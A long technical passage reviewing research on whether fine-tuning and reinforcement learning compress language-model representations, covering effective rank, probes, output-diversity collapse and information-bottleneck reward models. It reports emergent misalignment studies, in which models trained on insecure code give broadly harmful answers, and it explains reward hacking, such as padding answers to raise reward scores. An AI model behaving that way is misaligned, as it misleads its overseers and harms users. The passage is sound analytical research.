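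This doesn't necessarily contradict the steady rise in Tülu 3.1. Two curves can have the same shape across layers while one is slightly higher. Most of the divergence in OLMo2 32B was in the last few layers, and Li and colleagues' main measurements use the last layer. But an average over all layers might show almost no expansion during SFT, even if the last layer expanded.

The measured change also depends on the test text. *Less is More* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict hidden words in a dataset. It measured local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which representations vary within a small neighbourhood. Fine-tuning on task-oriented dialogues lowered the local dimension for those dialogues but hardly changed it for Wikipedia or Reddit text.

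A developer who tested that model only on Wikipedia would conclude that its geometry had stayed the same. Local dimension and effective rank can also move in opposite directions. If each cluster of representations flattens while the clusters move apart in new directions, the local dimension falls and the effective rank of the whole set can rise. Fine-tuning could therefore contract representations of similar prompts while expanding the space that different kinds of prompts occupy.

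### The comparison with contrastive learning

To explain why the rank rises during DPO, Li and colleagues compare the DPO loss with contrastive learning. Contrastive methods for images train a network to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar ones for different pictures. In earlier studies, these networks' representations used more directions as training went on, because the networks kept learning new features that separated matching pairs from non-matching ones.

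The algebra behind the comparison is short. Let a be DPO's implicit reward for the preferred response and b its implicit reward for the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is then

−log σ(a − b) = −log [ eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) ]

The fraction on the right is a softmax over two options, as in a standard contrastive loss with one positive and one negative example. If a = 2 and b = 1, the preferred response gets a share of 0.73. Training lowers the loss by raising that share towards 1.

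The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that DPO must raise effective rank. Contrastive image methods compare representations, so their loss directly moves vectors closer together or further apart. DPO compares how much the probabilities of two texts have changed since training began. A model could increase that difference by adjusting how its final layer turns representations into probabilities, without spreading the representations over more directions. DPO also uses one negative example per comparison, while contrastive image training usually uses many.

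Effective rank also rose during SFT, where the data contain no rejected responses. Expansion therefore doesn't require a contrast between good and bad responses, and DPO may expand representations for the same reason SFT does. Training a reward model is one way to test the contrastive account, because its loss has the same form as DPO's. If that form causes expansion, effective rank should also rise during reward model training.

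*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives both RLHF and DPO as ways of raising a lower bound on the mutual information between the model in training and the source of the preferred responses. The reward model is part of the estimator. Unlike the quantities on the information plane, this mutual information doesn't involve the activations at any layer. An increase in it is therefore not a fitting phase, and the derivation doesn't imply anything about how I(X;Z) changes.

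### Links between rank and behaviour

Li and colleagues suspected that representations expand during SFT because the model is memorising its training examples, which would make it less reliable on other kinds of prompts. To test this, they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo2 1B from different points in pretraining, each for two epochs on about 161,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. With more pretraining, the fine-tuned models' loss fell on held-out conversations from the same dataset, but it levelled off or rose slightly on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions.

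They also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and used another language model to compare the answers with those from the versions trained on Anthropic's data. The version trained on Anthropic's data won 14% of the comparisons when it started from an early checkpoint and 9% when it started from a late one. Li and colleagues conclude that models with more pretraining are more sensitive to the choice of SFT data.

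This experiment varied the length of pretraining, not the amount of expansion during SFT, so it doesn't test the proposed explanation for the expansion in Tülu 3.1. Longer pretraining changes a model's knowledge and skills along with its effective rank, and any of these could affect how it responds to fine-tuning. A more direct test would be to save several checkpoints from one SFT run and check whether performance on unfamiliar prompts falls as the effective rank rises.

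For RLVR, they used AMC-23, a set of American competition mathematics problems, and a score called pass@k. The model writes k answers to each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. Li and colleagues generated N = 512 answers per problem and counted the number of correct ones, c. They then calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include a correct one:

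pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than the DPO model when each gave 16 answers per problem. With 256 answers, the DPO model and an earlier checkpoint from the RLVR run both solved more than the 2,400-step model.

A model can score higher than another with 16 answers per problem but lower with 256 if it becomes more reliable on some problems and stops solving others. For example, on a benchmark with two problems, a model that solves the first almost every time and never solves the second scores 50% however many answers are allowed. A model with a 2% chance of solving either problem on each attempt scores about 28% with 16 answers and over 99% with 256.

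Li and colleagues suggest that higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions, and that RLVR reduces exploration by confining representations to fewer directions. Their evidence is also consistent with RLVR lowering effective rank and reducing exploration separately. Rewarding correct answers makes some solution methods more likely and others less likely, which could narrow the outputs even if the representations stayed the same. To find out whether effective rank affects exploration, researchers would have to change it while holding the reward training fixed, and then measure pass@256.

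### Preference information before and after post-training

Conklin and colleagues used soft entropy to compare Llama and Gemma models at the end of pretraining and at the end of post-training. They estimated preference information and information about the input text.

Preference information was consistently higher after post-training in the Llama models and Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no significant pattern. Information about the input changed very little. Conklin and colleagues conclude that most of the compression happens during pretraining, while post-training changes which information the model keeps.

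In the information plane, these models moved up without moving much to the left. This looks like fitting without net compression, but comparing endpoints can't show what happened in between. Estimated information about the input might have risen from 0.10 to 0.13 during SFT and fallen back to 0.10 during reinforcement learning, or it might have stayed at 0.10 throughout. The endpoints would be the same in both cases, although the model would have gone through a compression phase only in the first.

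The comparison doesn't show which stage added the preference information, because each post-trained release went through several kinds of training. SFT might account for much of the increase. The preference labels also came from the Tülu 3 dataset, not from the data that Meta and Google used to train these models. Some of the increase may again reflect a better ability to recognise correct answers.

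No published study appears to have tracked mutual information between representations and either the prompt or the preference label across checkpoints of a single DPO or RLHF run. That measurement is needed to tell whether preference training has fitting and compression phases in the 2017 sense.

### What probes and features show between checkpoints

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a narrower quantity in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They gave models prompts that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. The correct answer was always in the prompt, so a probe could test whether the model's activations still identified the right task.

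They applied this test to OLMo2 7B after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR.

| Checkpoint | Wrong answers out of 400 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 78.7% |
| SFT | 58 | 95.3% |
| DPO | 49 | Little further change |
| RLVR | 48 | Little further change |

This detail of the prompt became easier for a probe to read during SFT and stayed that way. Probe accuracy isn't mutual information, and a base model might hold the same information in a form that a simple probe can't read. Still, the result gives no sign that SFT, DPO or RLVR discarded this detail. The result may not be typical, because many fine-tuning examples reward correct recall of the prompt. A better test for compression would use a detail that never affects the right response.

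Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed an Olmo 3 7B model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding problems. This model had skipped SFT and DPO. When the prompt contained ten pairs, its share of correct answers fell from 59% to 51%, but a probe showed no clear trend in how well the answer could be read from its activations.

Another comparison used two kinds of probe during training on a coding reward. One was fitted on the starting model and applied unchanged to later checkpoints, where its accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 71.4%. The other was refitted at each checkpoint, and its accuracy dropped only to 79.2%. Refitting the probe to the rearranged representations therefore removed about half of the apparent loss. The rest might be lost information, or information that a linear probe can no longer read. Tracking only the fixed probe would probably overestimate how much the model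 had forgotten.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can identify and compare between models. During supervised fine-tuning, some of the most prominent features appeared early and stayed near the top of the ranking, and later changes were mostly small. During reinforcement learning, many features entered and left the top ranks from one checkpoint to the next.

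Features therefore seem to change quickly early in SFT and more slowly later. This is a kind of two-stage learning, but it doesn't imply compression, because a model can refine its features without losing information about its input. In reinforcement learning, the features kept changing throughout, so if there is a compression phase, we have no reason to expect it to begin when the features stop changing.

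### Why low-rank updates don't imply compressed representations

Several studies report that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in only a few directions or places. This doesn't imply that the model's representations become simpler, because the rank of a weight update and the rank of a representation are separate quantities.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) studies GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLVR. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, scores them and subtracts the group's average score. If one of four answers is correct, it gets +0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. Training makes every token in the correct answer more likely and every token in the others less likely. If all four are correct or all are wrong, the adjusted scores are zero and the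 model learns nothing from that prompt.

Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Nemotron model on grade-school mathematics with groups of two, four and eight answers. They arranged the gradients for selected layers in a matrix with one row per answer and found an effective rank of about 2 for every group size. Their formula for effective rank differs from the one Li and colleagues used, but it also gives k when k directions are equally strong.

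A matrix with two rows can't have a rank above 2, so the result for groups of two was almost inevitable. The results for groups of four and eight are more informative, and suggest that the answers to one prompt change the weights in similar or opposite directions. But the matrix contains neither the model's representations nor the total change in its weights over training. GRPO adds the rows to get the gradient, and different prompts produce different gradients, so their sum over thousands of steps can have a much higher rank.

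*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured the total update accumulated over training. In Qwen3 8B, trained on a benchmark of agent tasks, the total update from reinforcement learning had a higher effective rank in the deeper layers than the one from an SFT run. These results don't support a general rule that reinforcement learning produces lower-rank updates than SFT.

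An update can also change few weights without having a low rank. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of a model's weights. For example, adding 1 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of the weights, but the update has rank 1,000, the maximum possible.

Even a low-rank update can either raise or lower the effective rank of a representation. Take a layer with two units that receive independent inputs of equal variance. The first unit multiplies its input by 1 and the second by 0.5, which gives the representation an effective rank of 1.65. The table shows the effect of changing only the second weight, which is a rank-1 update in each case.

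| Change to the second weight | Effective rank of the representation | Can you recover both inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| −0.4 | 1.06 | Yes |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | No |

The first update expands the representation, the second contracts it reversibly, and the third destroys information. The rank of the update doesn't distinguish these cases. A full-rank update, by contrast, can rotate every representation without changing its effective rank or its information about the input.

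Qi and colleagues found that post-training mostly redirects signals instead of changing the strength of existing connections. They studied 12 sequences of post-training in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, covering SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. Their method writes each pretrained weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions that the matrix responds to, the columns of U are the output directions it produces, and the singular values in Σ are the strengths of the connections between them. For an update ΔW, they then compute

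P = UᵀΔWV

The diagonal entries of P change the strengths of existing connections. The other entries connect input directions to different output directions. The rest of the update may involve directions the original matrix did not use.

The singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 in every case. Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling and gives the largest values the most weight, so it could miss changes in the small ones. Qi and colleagues therefore also removed the diagonal part of each update and tested the model on mathematics. In 24 of the 25 training steps that had improved the average score by at least one point, the score without the diagonal part stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception was a small model that had learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell by 20.3 points, and it often kept reconsidering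 its answer without reaching a conclusion.

These results concern weights, but representations can change a lot even when the weights' singular values stay fixed. Suppose two inputs have variances of 1 and 0.01, and a layer's two connections have strengths of 1 and 0.1. If the strong connection carries the more variable input, the output variances are 1 and 0.0001, and the output's effective rank is about 1. If training swaps which input each connection carries, both output variances become 0.01 and the effective rank is 2. The layer has the same singular values in both cases, and you can recover both inputs exactly from its output.

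## Are sudden changes in behaviour or narrower answers signs of compression?

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour abruptly, and it often makes the model's answers less varied. Neither effect is enough to show a compression phase, because both can happen while the model's representations keep all their information about the input. They are easy to mistake for one because an abrupt change seems to split training into two stages, and less varied answers resemble compression.

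### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the best-known abrupt change. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. They call it "emergent misalignment" when training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

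Fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. Models did not become broadly misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same insecure code with prompts that explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes.

To see when the misalignment develops, Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on secure or insecure code and tested it every 10 steps. For about 40 steps, the probability of misaligned answers changed quickly in both kinds of run. After that, it kept rising steadily in the insecure runs but levelled off or fell in the secure runs. The code written by the two groups of models had already begun to differ before step 40.

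In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found a clearer gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in misalignment between the versions trained on insecure and secure code stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply.

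The models learned the task first, and their behaviour changed in some other way later. This resembles fitting followed by compression, but neither study measured how much information the representations kept about the prompts. The gap between the two changes may also be partly due to the detection method. Schreiber and Goldstein tested for a statistically significant difference using 720 scored completions per model, so they could have missed a small earlier rise.

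### The search for an internal transition

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a matching change inside the model in *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*. They built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, which produced misalignment in up to 40% of answers. They then reduced the training to a very small change in the weights using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. In its smallest form, rank 1, the correction to a layer's output is

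s · b(a·x)

Here x is the layer's input, a and b are learned vectors, and s is a fixed scale. The number a·x sets how strongly the correction responds to the input, and b is the direction it adds to the output.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to look for a sudden change in these vectors. You subtract a vector's value at one step from its values 5 steps earlier and 5 steps later, then compute the cosine between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it has turned a right angle, and 1 if it has doubled back. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), the model learned the misalignment direction within a narrow window of training steps.

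A model's behaviour may not change at the same time as its weights. A common marker of rapid learning is a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weights. According to Truong, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changes well after this peak. They also divided the total shift in the model's behaviour into parts. Schreiber and Goldstein's summary says that changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the shift, and that alignment got worse last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

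A developer who used the gradient peak to date the change in behaviour would therefore place it too early. The gradient switch reported in 2017 was also an unreliable sign of phases, because it occurred even in networks that never compressed.

Learning a misalignment direction would not be compression, even if it happened in a single step. Suppose fine-tuning added the same vector to a layer's activations for every prompt. The model might then give harmful answers to every prompt, but the distances between activations for different prompts would not change. Subtracting the vector would recover the old activations, so I(X;Z) and effective rank would also stay the same. A rank-1 correction is a little more flexible because a·x depends on the input, but it can remove at most one of the thousands of directions in the output of the weight matrix it modifies.

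### The challenge to the internal transition

Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and also tried the opposite order with a larger adapter. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. They counted an answer as misaligned if another language model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

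The risky advice produced misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found no internal transition that reliably matched it. In the first phase, the rank-1 vectors changed direction sharply at around step 200, with no corresponding change in the misalignment rate. In later phases, the vectors changed direction many times, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. The gradient norm had no clear spike apart from one that they considered spurious.

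At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and further training on risky advice could not misalign it again. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again, so the apparently lasting realignment had depended on answer length, a superficial property of the data.

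The results from Rao and colleagues weaken the claims that a turn in the adapter generally marks the start of misalignment and that a few good examples remove misalignment permanently. The team reproduced emergent misalignment, so the results don't show that it is an illusion.

The evidence against an internal transition is also limited, coming from one model and mainly one dataset. Rao and colleagues tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, so they could have missed a brief jump. They also appear to compare the turn in the rank-1 run with misalignment rates from a run that used the larger adapter, and the two runs may not have changed at the same time.

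### How gradual changes can look sudden

Counting answers below a cut-off can make a steady decline look like a jump. Suppose a model's alignment scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 points. As the average falls from 90 to 40, the share of answers scoring below 30 rises only from zero to about 2%, but it reaches 98% by the time the average falls to 20.

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the horizontal axis. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) plotted misalignment against training loss instead of training steps. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation. If the loss drops within a few steps, the same relationship will look abrupt on a plot against steps.

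The softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, can also make a change more abrupt. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained five small models to complete ten sentences whose correct last word had a close competitor, such as "shame" and "guilt". They measured how far each model favoured the correct word, and sometimes almost all of the change in this measure happened in one training step. These jumps still occurred when they used LoRA and kept the vocabulary's word vectors fixed. They concluded that the softmax caused the jumps.

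Their experiment doesn't rule out a change in the model's representations, because LoRA still altered the layers that compute them. But a softmax can produce this effect. If the difference between two words' scores rises steadily from −4 to 4, the first word's share of their combined probability rises from 2% to 98%. About half of that rise happens while the difference is between −1.1 and 1.1.

### Default collapse and lost steerability

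Training can also narrow the perspectives a model expresses. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In default collapse, the model almost always answers from the same perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. In steerability loss, the model becomes less able to adopt a different perspective when the prompt specifies one.

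They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question's two options represented opposite ends of a cultural-value scale, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested it on held-out questions. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

Default collapse occurred with all three methods. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. The models were easy to steer at first but became harder to steer as training continued. In the RLHF and DPO runs, steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

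A model that fails to follow an instruction may be unable to tell which answer fits the instruction, or it may recognise that answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they described one perspective to the model and asked which option expressed it. The model failed this test on most of the questions where steering had failed.

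This is closer to a loss of information than default collapse is, since the model no longer seems to distinguish the two options. However, some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option could still generate arguments for that side in their own words, which suggests that the distinction survived in some form. This ability declined with further training.

Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the final Llama checkpoints on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on held-out questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Such a quick recovery suggests that the models had not lost much of the underlying information, but the extra training could have rebuilt the distinction. Dierking and colleagues also note that the recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so some of the improvement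 may have carried over directly from one task to the other.

### Entropy collapse after long supervised tuning

Narrower outputs can make later reinforcement learning less effective. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen coding model for 1 to 5.8 epochs, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

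| | 1 epoch of SFT | 5.8 epochs of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first generated token | 0.227 nats | 0.120 nats |
| Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | 0.151 | 0.187 |
| Highest pass@10 during reinforcement learning | 0.806 | 0.481 |

The version that looked best before reinforcement learning did worst during it. The gap was smaller in a more thorough evaluation with 128 answers per problem. After reinforcement learning, pass@10 was 0.597 for the version with 1 epoch of SFT and 0.553 for the version with 5.8 epochs.

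Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to groups in which every answer gets the same reward, which provide no training signal under GRPO. With a success rate of p and groups of eight answers, the probability of such a group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This exceeds one half when p is below about 0.083. In one run with 5.8 epochs of SFT, the success rate had fallen to 0.020 by step 200, and at that rate about 85% of groups would provide no signal.

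This explains why learning stalled once success had become rare, but not why the success rate fell. Low variety alone wouldn't cause that, since a model that always writes the same correct program has a success rate of 1. A larger DeepSeek model, which started with success rates of 0.35 to 0.41, didn't fail this way. Its highest pass@10 was between 0.86 and 0.89 however long the SFT had lasted.

Before reinforcement learning, pass@64 stayed between 0.897 and 0.932 across the Qwen versions. Longer SFT had made the first token less varied, but the model could still solve about as many problems in 64 attempts. If SFT had erased the information needed for some solutions, pass@64 should have fallen.

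The training algorithm also affects how much outputs narrow. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move the model towards those that earn more reward. When they trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, its token entropy on a separate science test fell substantially under GRPO but stayed largely stable under evolution strategies. Across the models and tests in that setting, GRPO-trained models scored below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Li and colleagues' AMC-23 experiment had found a similar loss with many attempts. Evolution strategies improved average scores at 1, 16 and 32 attempts, although GRPO gained more at one attempt.

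### Output variety is not information about the input

The variety of a model's answers to one prompt is a different quantity from I(X;Z), which depends only on the model's activations. A language model computes one set of activations for the prompt before it starts to answer, and its answers vary because it samples tokens at random. When answers narrow, this sampling has become more predictable.

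The entropy of a model's answers and the information they carry about the prompt can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model receives two equally common prompts and answers each with "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability. The answers to each prompt have 1 bit of entropy but carry no information about which prompt the model received. After training, the model always answers "yes" to the first prompt and "no" to the second. The entropy for each prompt has dropped to zero, but the answer now carries 1 bit about the prompt. The model computes its answer from its representation, so the representation must also carry at least 1 bit about the prompt.

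Measurements of real models also suggest that output variety and internal geometry can change in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much the meaning of answers varied at each training stage of the Olmo 3 7B models. The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
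|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained on reasoning traces) | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Instruct (trained on more varied sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 |

Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO in Tülu 3.1, and the Olmo models' outputs narrowed during the same two stages. This only suggests that representations expand while outputs narrow, because the results come from different models. Measuring effective rank and output diversity on the same checkpoints would show whether both happen together.

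SFT doesn't necessarily narrow outputs, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave a model's answers less varied or more varied than the data it is meant to imitate. With more training data, the variety of the answers moved closer to that of the data.

### Two clusters, one answer

A small example shows how a model can keep a distinction internally and still give uniform answers. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is −2 when the prompt asks for a collectivist answer and 2 when it asks for an individualist one, so the two kinds of prompt form separate clusters. The second number is 1 for both. The last step computes a score,

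score = u × (first number) + v × (second number)

and gives the individualist answer with probability σ(score), using the same logistic function as the DPO loss. At the start, u = 2 and v = 0. The scores are −4 and 4, and the model follows the request 98% of the time.

Training could make the model give the individualist answer at least 98% of the time to both kinds of prompt in any of these ways:

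| What training changes | Scores for the two kinds of prompt | Can a probe tell them apart? | Does a stronger prompt restore both answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last step favours one answer (u = 2, v = 8) | 4 and 12 | Yes | Yes |
| The last step ignores the request (u = 0, v = 4) | 4 and 4 | Yes | No |
| The clusters merge (first number becomes 0; u = 2, v = 4) | 4 and 4 | No | No |

The stronger prompt here changes the second number from 1 to 0. In the first row, this brings the scores back to −4 and 4. In the other two rows, both scores become 0, so the model picks an answer at random whatever the request.

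Only the last row shows compression, because the representation has lost the 1 bit that identified the request. In the first two rows the representations haven't changed, so they carry the same information about the request and have the same effective rank as before.

If a prompt restores the missing answers, the model must still have had the information to produce them. If the prompt doesn't restore them, the information may be gone, or the model may still have it but no longer use it in the last step. A probe can help distinguish these two cases.

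### Probes, prompts and restored layers

The "last step" in this example corresponds to everything a real model computes after the layer you are examining. Those later computations can hide differences that are present in the hidden layers, as *PR-OPD* (2026) illustrates. It trained probes to tell whether extra information in a model's context matched the current task or came from another attempt. Probes on three summaries of the output probabilities were right only 50–52% of the time, about the same as guessing, while probes on many of the hidden layers did much better. Someone who looked only at those summaries could wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the difference.

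As in the coding-reward experiment, probes need refitting at each checkpoint. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that a probe could separate reasoning problems from factual-recall questions both before and after GRPO, but that the direction separating them had changed.

Prompts can recover a good deal of variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models to list every valid answer to simple questions, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights covered 92% of the valid answers when it could give up to 100. A related method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several responses with their probabilities and draws one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for reaching less common answers without retraining. But some changes of format have little effect. When *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* made the Olmo 3 Think models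 answer without first writing out their reasoning, their answers stayed almost as uniform as before on nearly every task.

Testing the model on different prompts can also show that an apparent collapse is limited to some prompts. In an experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model was trained heavily on mathematics, and its answers shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because a bare answer was enough to earn the reward. On held-out prompts it still wrote normally, and the internal features associated with reasoning remained active.

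In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) took another approach, restoring a block of layers in post-trained models to their pretrained values. They chose the block using prompts for which they could calculate both the probability of a valid answer and the entropy over the valid answers, such as a request for a random whole number from 0 to 5. Restoring layers 12 to 17 of Llama 3.1 8B made its answers more varied in creative writing, open-ended questions and mathematics, with little loss of quality.

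The restored block was in the middle of the network, so the narrowing in that model did not come only from the final conversion of scores into words. The earlier layers kept their post-trained weights but still passed on enough information for the restored layers to produce varied answers.

Dierking and colleagues' models are the most useful to probe next, because they failed both to express the opposing perspective and to recognise it. Researchers could fit probes to the Llama and Gemma checkpoints from before any recognition tuning. If a probe could still tell which option expressed which perspective, the model still represented the distinction but its later layers had stopped using it. If probes succeeded on the original models but failed at every layer of these checkpoints, that would be much better evidence that training had removed the information.

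## What happens when compression is built into a reward model?

In ordinary fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether a model has lost information or only rearranged it. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the reward models used in RLHF discard information, then examines how they behave.

Building compression into a reward model is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to get high scores from the reward model without giving better answers. For example, raters often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to reward length itself, and the language model can then raise its score by padding its answers. A reward model that kept only the information relevant to preferences would have fewer weaknesses like this.

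### The variational information bottleneck

InfoRM uses a method that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. An ordinary reward model has one extra layer on top of a language model, which turns the last activations into a score. InfoRM puts a small noisy representation, the latent vector z, in between. It scores a prompt and response x in three steps:

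1. The encoder, which consists of the language model and an extra layer, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in the latent vector.
2. The model draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and computes z = μ(x) + s(x)ε.
3. A small network called the decoder turns z into the reward r(x).

For a comparison between a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

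L = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)) + β [KL(w) + KL(l)]

The first term is the usual reward model loss. KL(x) is the divergence between the encoder's distribution for x and a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every input:

KL(x) = ½ Σ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The sum runs over the numbers in the latent vector. The penalty is zero only if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. All inputs then give the same distribution, so z contains no information about x. A larger β means more compression here but less in the 1999 formula.

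Because the noise is part of the network, I(X;Z) is finite, whereas it would be infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs. The penalty also gives a true upper bound on it. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) sets out the derivation, which amounts to this identity:

average KL(x) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

Here p(z) is the distribution of latent vectors over all inputs, and r(z) is the standard normal distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average penalty is at least as large as the information.

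Suppose there are two equally common inputs and the latent vector is a single number. The table compares the true information with the penalty, converted to bits.

| Means for the two inputs | Noise s | True I(X;Z) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 0.91 bits | 2.89 bits |
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 bits | 1.18 bits |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.49 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

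The means and the noise are both half as large in the second row as in the first. The input is just as easy to identify, but the penalty falls by more than half. So a falling penalty doesn't prove that the latent vector has lost information, although a low penalty does guarantee that it holds little.

The first term of the loss gives a lower bound on how much information the latent vectors contain about raters' preferences. If the two responses appear in random order, the label for which one raters preferred has 1 bit of entropy. An average loss of 0.8 bits on new comparisons then means that the latent vectors contain at least 0.2 bits of information about the label.

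These bounds apply only to the latent vector. The layers below it are deterministic and may still hold every detail of the response. The language model that learns from the rewards has no bottleneck. The upper bound also depends on sampling the noise, so it wouldn't apply if a developer scored responses using only the means.

### Gains over ordinary reward models

The 2024 study began with a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model stood in for human raters. Miao and colleagues used its judgments to train Pythia reward models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter language model to score well on each reward model. Vicuna could also score the new answers, which showed whether the answers had really improved.

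Scores from an ordinary reward model with 1.4 billion weights kept rising late in training while Vicuna's scores fell. With InfoRM, both sets of scores kept rising, even when Miao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons.

An extended version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), tests the method on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The reward models were trained for one epoch on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, with a latent vector of 128 or 256 numbers. After PPO, GPT-4 compared the language models' answers, judging each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM-trained model won and lost, and the rest were ties.

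| Base model | Ordinary reward model, helpful prompts | Ordinary reward model, harmless prompts | Ordinary with KL penalty, helpful prompts | Ordinary with KL penalty, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 7.6 | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5 / 20.1 | 69.2 / 6.5 | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5 / 8.6 | 68.6 / 9.5 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
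| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1 / 13.4 | 69.7 / 5.9 | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 |

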